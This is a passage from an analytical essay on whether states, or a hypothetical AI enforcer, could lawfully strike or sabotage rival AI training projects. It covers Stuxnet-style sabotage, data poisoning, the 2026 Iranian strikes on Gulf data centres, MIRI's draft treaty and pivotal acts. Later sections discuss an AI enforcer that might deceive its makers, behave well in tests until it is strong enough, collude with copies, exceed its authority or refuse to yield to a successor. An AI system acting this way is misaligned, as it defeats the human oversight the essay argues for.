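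Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change, but they concede that building a superintelligence is "not yet widely viewed as a grave escalation". Opinion could change, especially after a disaster. They draw a comparison with mutual assured destruction, which they say would have sounded absurd in 1930, but it does not help their case much, because governments came to live with that strategy without agreeing that either side could lawfully strike first. Governments that came to see these projects as intolerable could also ban them by treaty, which would be clearer than calling them attacks.

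### A reactor and a training run

Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran's nuclear programme breaks down in several ways that affect a claim of self-defence.

| | Reactor | Training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible milestones | Construction, delivery of fuel, start-up | Construction of the data centre, but a dangerous run may look like any other work |
| Inspection | IAEA inspectors account for the fuel under a treaty | No comparable treaty or inspectorate |
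| Civilian use | Research, medicine or power | The same chips may run services for banks and hospitals |
| After a strike | The owner has to rebuild and find new fuel | The owner may have a copy of the model elsewhere |

Inspectors at Osirak could look for a missing fuel rod, and analysts could argue about how long Iraq would need to collect 5 kg of plutonium. There is no agreed equivalent for AI, so a government would find it very hard to produce the credible evidence that Nolte and Randelzhofer want from any state that strikes first.

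Even more important, a model can be copied, because it is a set of numbers, and developers normally save partly trained versions during training. A strike in the fifth month could destroy the building while the latest version survived at another site. The owner would need new chips to continue, so the attacker would gain time, perhaps a lot. But force is lawful only if it is needed to avert an attack, and that is harder to argue if the owner can resume the project.

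Israel said it bombed the Osirak reactor before start-up to avoid spreading radioactive material. An attacker that feared an AI model would be copied would have a similar reason to strike early, before the model was worth copying. But that is also when it would know least about what the system could do and what anyone meant to do with it.

### Stuxnet and the threshold for cyber force

A government is more likely to begin with computer sabotage than with bombs. *Superintelligence Strategy* likens hackers quietly degrading a rival's AI training to Stuxnet, the worm that made Iranian centrifuges destroy themselves. Many lawyers argue that Stuxnet was a use of force, though Corn and Jensen point out that no state has said so. Even if it was an unlawful use of force, Iran may not have gained a right to strike back, because that right requires an armed attack, which is a graver use of force.

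Physical damage makes Stuxnet a fairly strong example of cyber force, and operations against an AI project could do much less damage or about as much:

- **Stealing files** is espionage. No general rule of international law forbids it, although Lubin cites scholars who think that hacking into computers in another country violates its sovereignty.
- **Poisoning the training data**, so that the finished system performs badly, is unlikely to be a use of force in Corn and Jensen's view.
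- **Disabling the cooling** so that the chips burn out would be closest to Stuxnet, and the victim could plausibly call it force.

Sabotage that falls short of a use of force can still break the rule against intervention, which bars a state from coercing another over matters the other state is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think carefully designed sabotage could avoid breaking this rule, depending on the saboteur's aim. The operation may be coercive if the aim is to dictate the other state's choices.

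Sabotage meant to deter a rival's project looks like coercion, because it aims to make the rival give up a programme that present law allows it to pursue. Secret sabotage may avoid this problem. A saboteur that only wants the system to fail has a better legal argument, but it sends the rival no warning. Corn and Jensen wrote about American operations against China, but their reasoning would equally allow China to poison American data.

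### Countermeasures and the plea of necessity

A state needs no legal excuse for unfriendly acts that break no obligation. It can refuse to sell advanced chips, for example, unless a trade treaty requires the sale. For measures that would otherwise be unlawful, the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility recognise two excuses that might apply here.

When one state breaches international law, the injured state may respond with a countermeasure, which is a breach of its own meant to make the first state comply. The countermeasure must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and free of force. The injured state must normally demand compliance first. An operation that froze a rival's training run might qualify, but one that burned out the chips would be very hard to reverse.

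The main obstacle to countermeasures is finding an earlier breach. Corn and Jensen conclude that AI research is not usually a prohibited intervention, so it does not give rivals a ground for countermeasures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the human right to life obliges states to take precautions against AI that could kill on a vast scale. If so, a government that let a reckless project continue would be breaking the law. But a state owes this duty mainly to people under its own jurisdiction, so a foreign government might struggle to enforce it. The duty to prevent serious cross-border harm, often invoked in pollution disputes, is more promising because states owe it to one another. A treaty limiting AI projects would be better still, at least against the states that joined it.

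The plea of necessity requires no earlier breach, so it fits the fear of losing control of an AI better than self-defence does. A state may rely on it only if its act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. This standard allows for a more distant threat than the traditional test for self-defence does, but it requires much greater certainty. Experts disagree about whether a superintelligence would escape its developers' control, so a government could not easily call the disaster certain.

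Two further limits would block many claims of necessity. The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, which rules out shutting down computers that its hospitals and banks depend on. A state also cannot plead necessity if it helped create the danger, and a government racing to build its own superintelligence would find that hard to deny. The plea cannot excuse aggression, so at most it could cover sabotage well short of an air strike.

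### Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

A state has already attacked data centres, though in a war that had begun for other reasons. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, another drone damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, apparently by landing nearby. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the strikes crippled two of the three clusters of data centres in Amazon's UAE region. Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the Gulf.

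Iran damaged a second Amazon site in Bahrain in April. SMEX, a digital rights group, cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces also struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Guards listed 18 companies as possible targets in late March, and that in October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened anyone in the region who gave AI companies money, land or energy to support attacks on Iran.

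Iran gave a military reason for the first strikes. Fortune (2026) quotes the Fars News Agency as saying that Iran hit the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Abuwasel reports that the Guards presented that role as fact. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests broader aims, including hurting American technology companies and using up the Gulf states' air defences.

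#### Were they military objectives?

Under the law on conduct in war, an attacker may target an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud, but an Amazon building can be a target only if that building itself is serving the military or is about to do so.

The Just Security article found no public evidence that any country's forces were using the sites that Iran hit. American rules generally require government data to stay in the United States or on military premises. The armed forces may have had more reason to run AI systems in the Gulf, because computers close to the fighting respond faster, but that is a guess. Under the prevailing rule, an attacker in doubt about an object must treat it as civilian. The explanation from Fars therefore counts against Iran, since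 an attacker has to establish what a building is for before bombing it. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accepts that military use would make a serious case for targeting a data centre, but it also finds no proof of such use at these sites.

Lawyers also disagree about buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that military use makes the whole building a target, so an attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The Red Cross would require the attacker to weigh that damage and to choose a narrower method, such as a cyber operation, if feasible. This approach protects civilians better, but it is hard to apply because outsiders seldom know what a particular server does. In 2021 an accidental fire at one data centre in Strasbourg took more than 3.6 million web pages offline, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026),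 and few people could have listed in advance who would suffer.

These rules apply only once a war exists, so a state cannot use them to justify starting one. During a war, though, a data centre training a system for military use could well be a lawful target. According to the Just Security article, having trained a model in the past is not enough to make a site a target. Once the developers had finished and moved the model elsewhere, the site might no longer be a lawful target, and bombing it would do less to stop them.

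#### What the damage showed about copying and protection

More than six months after the first strikes, the damaged sites were still mostly offline. Amazon said it had no way left to recover data that its customers in Bahrain had not already moved. So a strike can destroy information permanently, but only if nobody has kept a copy out of reach, and the developers of a valuable AI model would have strong reason to keep one.

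The Gulf states began to consider how to protect their data centres. Officials in the Emirates have suggested building them underground, according to the Hindustan Times article *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. The article adds that AI data centres are usually much larger than the sites Iran hit, and so easier to hit. EnterpriseAM reports that the Emirates may also spread a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country. Neither plan was final, but both would make a later strike harder, as Iraq's dispersal of its nuclear work did after 1981.

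### Lubin's rules for the years before a war

Lubin wants international law to regulate how states prepare for war, long before anyone has to decide whether an attack is imminent. He calls this *jus ante bellum* (just preparation for war), a term he takes from moral philosophy. The rules would cover weapons development, advance placement of forces and malware, intelligence work and military training.

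His example is an imaginary fleet of drones called Emberstrike. Its engineers train it on battles in open countryside, but the army sends it into a city. The drones flag people repairing rooftop antennas as suspicious. They produce so many alerts that the operators cannot check them, and commanders start approving strikes on incomplete information. The engineers made the decisive mistakes in peacetime, when most of the law of war did not yet apply.

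Some existing duties apply in peacetime, but Lubin finds them weak. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful. The United States, India, Iran and Israel never joined it, and only a handful of its 174 members have said publicly they carry out such reviews. War crimes require a link to an armed conflict, and prosecutors have rarely pursued companies under international criminal law.

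To fill the gap, Lubin thinks military AI may need its own treaty, while in other areas lawyers could read existing duties more broadly. For example, states have a duty under the same protocol to keep military objectives away from civilians, and he argues that this duty already applies in peacetime. Applied to data centres, it would mean keeping military work off the servers that banks and hospitals use, so that an enemy had less reason to bomb them.

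He does not discuss preventive strikes, but rules of this kind would be a better response to a dangerous AI project than a wider right of self-defence. A worried government could check whether the developer had carried out the required tests, which is easier than predicting whether its leaders will order an attack in two years. If the developer had not, the breach could justify countermeasures without treating a training run as an armed attack.

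The proposal would have to be extended considerably to do this. Lubin is mainly concerned with military systems that will kill the wrong people in a war, whereas a commercial laboratory might build a superintelligence that no army had ordered. The duty to review weapons might not cover such a system. He also leaves open how anyone would monitor preparations that states keep secret. A rule will do little to reassure a rival that fears a hidden project if the rival cannot check compliance. The states with the most advanced AI would also first have to agree to be bound.

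## When an AI enforcer could act against a rival project

A treaty on dangerous AI projects would need inspectors to check that states complied and someone to stop those that didn't. Some writers would give part of that work to an AI enforcer, a system with authority to uphold a short list of shared rules worldwide, by force if necessary. Nobody has built one, and no law provides for one. Whether it could rightly attack a rival project depends largely on who gave it the authority and who can overrule it.

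### Singletons, nannies and pivotal acts

In his 2006 essay *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world with a single decision-making agency at the top that could prevent any threat to its supremacy. This "singleton" could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

Bostrom later gave a reason for wanting something of the kind in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. One day someone may draw a black ball, a technology that will destroy civilisation unless governments can control everyone who might use it. In one example, anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Existing police forces could not stop every fanatic in such a world, so preventing disaster would require much more intrusive policing and much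 stronger global government. Bostrom offered this as a hypothesis and acknowledged that such powers could also serve a tyranny.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked in 2012 whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny" to hold back dangerous technologies until people understood them better. The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people and would control worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. He wanted it to be strongly inhibited from doing anything most people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

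Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks a superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. He argued in 2022 that the first developers of a sufficiently powerful AI must use it for a single "pivotal act" that stops anyone else from building one that destroys the world. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI systems.

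The online essay *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* argues that such a first strike would be necessary only if some weapon within an advanced AI's reach favoured either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if someone could build that weapon cheaply or in secret. If the weapon needed rare materials, as nuclear weapons need uranium, governments would have some chance of enforcing a ban. The essay argues that both conditions will probably hold, because an attacker needs only one weapon that works, while a defender has to be ready for all of them. A reader objected that Russia could also choose how to attack Ukraine, and still failed to defeat it.

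### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that a careless project could cause human extinction even if the first powerful AI is safe. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he denies that its developers should therefore attack everyone else's hardware. His main objection is that planning such an attack would do harm long before anyone carried it out. Other laboratories would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, so they would race harder and take more risks. Once the developers were able to strike, they would feel pressure to do so before someone could stop them.

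Critch also thinks the plan is unnecessary, because a laboratory could show its system's surprising abilities to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate the technology. A critic replied in the comments that governments have not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although that danger is easier to see. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that demonstrations alone will produce a treaty, but it does not rebut the point about racing.

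Another commenter asked what the developers would do after destroying the chips. Governments would treat them as enemies and rebuild the factories, so to make the pivotal act last, the developers would have to be able to defeat every army and then keep watch and prevent rebuilding indefinitely.

Critch wants humanity to have ways of shutting down a runaway AI, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AI developers holding them. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests that several states and companies could each build part of such a system. Yudkowsky asked in reply who would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. Someone else asked whether a system in the United States would fire at a suspected rogue AI in China. Dividing control among many institutions would make abuse harder,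 but they would still have to agree on whether to fire in such a case.

### Airstrikes under a treaty

Yudkowsky later called on governments to enforce a worldwide ban on large training runs, in a 2023 article for *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. If a country that had not agreed to the ban built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce the ban.

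MIRI's governance researchers turned this approach into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that the United States and China would start it and other countries would join later. The parties would monitor any training run that used more than 10²² computing operations and ban any above 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep a cluster in a monitored facility if it was more powerful than 16 leading AI chips from 2025, which were together worth roughly $500,000 that year.

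Article XII of the draft covers "Protective Actions":

- A party may act on "credible evidence" that any state or group, whether or not it has joined, is trying to build a superintelligence or "imminently intends" to.
- Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
- It may then sabotage the project, seize chips or bomb hardware. It may not seek territory or a change of government, and it must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping.
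- Other parties agree not to retaliate or to treat a measured action as aggression. An Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

The draft bases these powers on Article 51 of the Charter and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". But "imminently" in the draft describes the start of a project, not an attack. Most Protective Actions would therefore be preventive strikes, which are unlawful under both the strict and the customary readings of Article 51.

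A treaty cannot change this for states that stay out of it, because it does not bind them without their consent. Article 103 of the Charter also gives obligations under the Charter priority over those in other treaties. MIRI's draft has a better claim to legality between its own parties, who would have agreed in advance to accept limited force. The African Union's founding treaty similarly lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. But lawyers disagree about how far advance consent goes and whether a state can withdraw it. Under the draft, a state that left the agreement would still be subject to Protective Actions.

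MIRI's precedents offer less support than they seem to. Chapter VII of the UN Charter gives powers to the Security Council, not to individual states. Stuxnet, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the 2025 strikes on Iran show that states take such action, but no state openly defended Stuxnet as lawful, and the legality of the Iraq and Iran strikes was disputed. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text that accompanies a book, says that its drafters are not well versed in international law and expect specialists to revise their work.

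The 2025 draft also leaves review to an Executive Council that would at first consist only of the United States and China and would decide unanimously. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own data centre, or a finding that its own airstrike was excessive, though each could still use its own spies to check on the other. In the version for the book, a council of fifteen decides by majority, which removes the veto but gives the most powerful states less reason to join.

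### Police powers instead of self-defence

In MIRI's scheme, states are the enforcers. Replacing them with an AI system would further weaken the claim of self-defence, because Article 51 protects a state that suffers an armed attack, and an AI system is not a member of the UN and has no territory or population to defend. If a government operates the system, it is that government's instrument and may do no more than the government could. If the system is meant to act for everyone, it needs authority delegated by others.

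An AI enforcing rules against rival projects would be more like a police officer than a threatened nation. An officer enforces rules that someone else has made, answers to a court, and can stop a crime without being in danger. Under the police model, an enforcer could act when a project broke a rule, without waiting for an armed attack, but it could use much less force. UN principles adopted in 1990 let police intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life, so an officer may search a building over a broken rule but may not blow it up.

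At present only the Security Council could give an enforcer such powers over states that had not agreed to them. As the High-level Panel of 2004 pointed out, the Council can authorise force well before a threat is imminent. It has given such mandates only to states and to organisations run by people, and any permanent member could veto a mandate for a machine. States could consent by treaty, but the enforcer would then have authority only over the states that consented.

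The comparison with the police also fails in one important way. A state can disarm or dismiss a police officer because he is much weaker than it is, but an AI enforcer able to stop an American or Chinese project against the government's will might be stronger than any state that tried to dismiss it.

### Could a machine lawfully strike earlier?

The legal scholars Grimal and Pollard (2022) argue in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* that advanced robots should be able to authorise lawful self-defence against a grave threat that is not yet imminent. They imagine robots that choose among possible actions without human supervision. They call their position "highly provocative" and accept that existing law does not generally allow it.

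Grimal and Pollard start from the difficulty of showing that force is a last resort when the attack is years away. A state that strikes in 2021 to prevent an attack in 2029 seems to have eight years to try something else. They reply that a machine could calculate every move in advance and apply the test of necessity as it would stand in 2029. If it found that nothing else would have worked, and that acting sooner would do less harm, it could strike in 2021. It would also have to count the harm likely to follow the war. They compare the machine to a chess engine, which works through the opening, the middle game and the ending.

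The comparison with chess is weak because both players can see the whole board and the rules never change, whereas governments hide their weapons, change their minds and lose elections. If there is a one-in-five chance in each of the eight years that a treaty, a new government or a technical failure will end the threat, the chance that the threat lasts until 2029 is 0.8⁸, or about 17 per cent. A machine could therefore predict each year's events fairly well and still have little reason to expect the attack.

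Grimal and Pollard count a chess engine's ability to choose moves that a human may not understand as an advantage. In law, this would be a serious defect, because necessity is an objective test and a state has to give reasons that judges can examine. A machine's unexplained prediction would be harder to check than a minister's account of secret intelligence.

Even if their argument succeeded, it would not create an enforcer, because the right of self-defence would still belong to the state and the machine would decide when to use it. Much of the article is about influence campaigns, in which one state uses propaganda to destabilise another, perhaps until its people take up arms. A government that let a machine run such a campaign against a possible future enemy might start the conflict it wanted to avoid.

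### Would the enforcer stay within its authority?

An enforcer would have to stay within its authority even when exceeding it would help with the task. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that a system too weak to shut down the world's AI chips is no use for a pivotal act. But he also argues that a system strong enough to do it would have to work in dangerous fields such as nanotechnology, and that its developers would struggle to make it pursue the goals they intended.

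Critch warns that an AI carrying out such an attack might be deceiving its makers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's researchers raise a similar doubt about the more modest task of using early AI systems to help make later ones safe. They argue that the early systems might not share their makers' goals and might not be controllable, and that confidence on either point would be hard to justify.

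These arguments come from people who already expect advanced AI to be dangerous, and they do not show how often an enforcer would exceed its authority. But states would need strong evidence that an enforcer was reliable before giving it weapons. Good behaviour in tests would not be enough, because a deceptive system could obey every rule until it was strong enough to break them.

Having several AI systems check one another would help only if they had different faults. Copies of one model would probably have the same ones, and separate models might collude.

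People make mistakes too, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (Leys, 2020) gives an example. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The submarine's officers had been out of contact with their command for two days, and the temperature on board had reached 45 degrees. They thought the Americans were trying to sink them, and they had permission to fire a nuclear torpedo without asking Moscow. Soviet rules required the consent of the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused because he did not believe it was an attack.

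Leys thinks that autonomous weapons might improve compliance with the law in a crisis if they follow the right rules, but also discusses false alarms, enemies who trick the machine, and rival algorithms that interact disastrously. On the submarine B-59, a computer would not have been exhausted by the heat, as the crew was. But if it had orders to fire when attacked, it might have fired as soon as its software classified the depth charges as an attack. The crew did not fire because a rule let one doubtful officer stop everyone else.

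### Seven conditions for using force

The cases suggest that states should require the conditions below before they let an AI enforcer act against a project. These conditions are a proposal, not law, and meeting all of them would not make a strike lawful unless the Security Council had authorised it or the state concerned had validly consented.

| Condition | The failure behind it |
| --- | --- |
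| Publish the threshold for action beforehand | In 2002 the US government claimed a right to act against "emerging threats" without defining them |
| Show the evidence to outside reviewers | American analysts treated missing evidence in Iraq as a sign of concealment |
| Inspect and warn first | Israel bombed Syria's reactor before anyone had asked to inspect it |
| Use reversible measures before destructive ones | Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf permanently destroyed data belonging to civilians |
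| Have people approve any lethal force | Officers on B-59 mistook practice charges for an attack, and only a human refusal stopped them |
| Review every action and pay for mistakes | In 1981 the Security Council said Iraq was entitled to redress but did not make Israel pay |
| Apply the same rules to the enforcer's makers | Israel bombed an inspected reactor while keeping inspectors out of its own at Dimona |

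A threshold based on computing power is easy to publish, but it soon goes out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²² in four years, so the threshold would have to keep falling. MIRI would let the head of its proposed technical body change the threshold immediately, for up to thirty days. If a change makes a project illegal overnight, an enforcer should at least have to warn the owner before acting.

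In the version for the book, anyone who trains a system above the limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence. This avoids the need to prove what the developers intend, which was the hardest problem in Iraq and Iran. That assumption is a reasonable basis for demanding an inspection or stopping chip sales, but it is not enough to justify killing anyone, because the developers may only have wanted a better chatbot.

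The evidence should be something outsiders can check for themselves, such as chip shipments, electricity use and copies of training records. The enforcer's own confidence should not count as evidence, however accurate its past judgments have been.

The people who approve lethal force need to be independent as well as human. In 2003 Britain relied on its Prime Minister's judgement that Iraq was in breach of UN resolutions. Nobody on the approving panel should work for the government that wants the strike or the company that built the enforcer, and any member should be able to refuse consent, as Arkhipov did. States could also pay into a compensation fund before the enforcer starts work, as Buchanan and Keohane wanted states to deposit assets before a preventive war.

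Equal application is probably the hardest condition to meet. The company that built the enforcer would know its weaknesses and might have trained it to overlook the company's own projects. Separate inspectors would have to monitor the company, using tools it did not supply.

### Three projects

#### A secret project that refuses inspection

Suppose satellites detect the heat from a large unregistered data centre in a country that has joined the treaty, and the government refuses to admit inspectors. MIRI's draft requires access within 24 hours once the Executive Council calls for an inspection, so the refusal is a breach. The enforcer could report it and recommend sanctions or a stop to chip deliveries. If the government had accepted a remote lock on the chips, the enforcer could suspend their use until inspectors arrived.

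An AI enforcer should not destroy a suspected site only because its operators resist monitoring or deceive inspectors. MIRI itself expects armies and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring of large computers that have nothing to do with AI. Saddam Hussein's government deceived inspectors for years, yet it had no hidden weapons stockpiles in 2003. The case for a strike would be stronger if a staff member supplied training records that outside reviewers could confirm.

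If the country had never joined the treaty, its refusal would not be a breach. The enforcer could give its evidence to the Security Council, and other states could stop selling the country chips, but the enforcer would have no authority to disable the site.

#### An open project of equal capability

Suppose another country is openly training a system as capable as the enforcer. The developers admit inspectors and pass every safety test that the enforcer's makers had to pass. The enforcer has no case for using force, because its only possible objection is to the project's power. If power alone justified an attack, the project's government would have the same reason to attack the enforcer.

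MIRI's draft would avoid this problem by banning both systems. A machine able to restrain great powers would probably need far more training than the draft allows. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft's limit. States that sign a general ban could build a powerful enforcer only by exempting it. Countries without an exemption would have good reason to see the arrangement as a monopoly.

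The enforcer could still ask for more inspections if tests suggested that its rival was becoming unsafe. But it should have to accept the same inspections itself, on the same evidence.

#### A release that is hours away

In the third case, a company plans to publish a complete copy of its model at midnight. Outside testers have found that the model copies itself onto other computers and resists removal. Once thousands of people have downloaded it, nobody can recall it. The company has received the results and ignored two warnings.

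The enforcer's case is strongest here because the release is imminent, the evidence comes from outsiders, and waiting would end any chance of prevention. It should first block the upload and cut the company's servers off from the internet, steps that engineers can undo the next morning if the testers were wrong. Destroying the hardware would make sense only if this failed and no copy existed elsewhere. If there might be people in the building, the panel would have to approve the attack.

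Existing law would still not treat the release as an armed attack. A state that blocked the upload from abroad would have to rely on consent or perhaps on the plea of necessity, which fits a short interruption better than an airstrike. The enforcer's claim that only hours remained would also need checking, because governments that struck early have made similar claims.

### If waiting is fatal

Supporters of a pivotal act will object that even a short review could take too long. A hypothetical example shows how serious this objection is. Suppose an enforcer receives 100 alarms about releases that are hours away, and 70 are real. If it destroys the hardware every time, it makes 30 mistaken attacks. Suppose also that a two-hour human review would prevent 25 of those attacks but finish too late to stop 5 per cent of the real releases, or 3.5 on average. The review is then worthwhile only if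 a release does less than about seven times as much harm as a mistaken attack, and a release that might kill everyone is plainly worse than that.

The enforcer should immediately impose a reversible freeze on the project and hold the review during the freeze. It would then wrongly freeze 30 projects for two hours and wrongly destroy only 5, and it would prevent all 70 releases if the freeze worked every time.

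The means of freezing a project would have to be in place beforehand. MIRI mentions hardware locks that disable chips unless several countries keep renewing their permission. It also suggests switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but the locks are better because a mistaken freeze can be lifted. A freeze can still kill people if hospitals use the same servers, and somebody who could break into the system might shut down a rival's whole economy. A commenter on Critch's follow-up doubted that any program complex enough to recognise a rogue AI could be safe from a highly skilled hacker.

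If a project had no such locks and was hidden in a country that had never agreed to them, an enforcer could only destroy it or wait. If the danger were certain and everyone's life were at stake, destroying the project could be morally right, even though it would be illegal. McMahan's near-apocalyptic exception for preventive war would cover such a case. But an enforcer would rarely be certain, and a rule that let it kill whenever it claimed to be certain would let it bypass every other condition.

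### States that never agreed

MIRI's draft would apply force to countries that had refused to join and deny them advanced AI chips. Its supporters can reply that people outside a reckless project haven't agreed to its risk either, and that their consent matters too if one country's superintelligence could kill people everywhere.

This has some force as a moral argument. A man who stores explosives in a block of flats can't reasonably object to the fire regulations because he never voted for them. But he can usually vote for the people who make them, and the same regulations apply to his neighbours. A council of two superpowers would give most countries no vote on who makes the rules and no assurance that the rules apply equally. The version with elected seats and majority votes is fairer, at least to countries that join.

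A country that stays out may also doubt that the danger is real, or suspect that the leading AI powers want to keep the technology for themselves. The enforcer's founders could reduce some of that suspicion by sharing the benefits of safe AI and letting outsiders inspect the founders' own laboratories. But they would still be ruling over people who had not accepted their authority, which is a reason to limit the enforcer to very few rules, all about harm that crosses borders.

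### The enforcer's successor

Any system good enough to replace an enforcer would also be powerful enough to defeat it, so an enforcer instructed to stop dangerous projects could classify its own successor as one. Goertzel's design for an AI Nanny contains this conflict, because the Nanny must hand over control to a more intelligent AI but must also prevent technologies that threaten its ability to do its job. If the Nanny decides which instruction applies, it may never hand over control.

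This is the commitment problem again, with the enforcer as the declining power. The successor cannot prove it will use its strength well, and the enforcer will never be better placed to stop it than it is now.

States could reduce the danger by not letting the enforcer decide on its replacement. The enforcer's authority could end on a fixed date unless governments renewed it, and human inspectors could test the replacement. A fixed date would tempt some projects to wait until that authority ran out, so governments would need to have the replacement ready by then. MIRI's draft has no end date and provides for a review conference every three years, so the system would stay in place if the members could not agree to change it.

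Any such rule depends on the enforcer obeying it, which its makers could not guarantee. Keeping the enforcer weak enough for people to switch off would be safer. It could watch for violations and freeze chips that their owners had agreed to place under its control, while governments kept the weapons. But it could not stop a determined United States or China from finishing a project, and an enforcer strong enough to do so might be impossible to remove.
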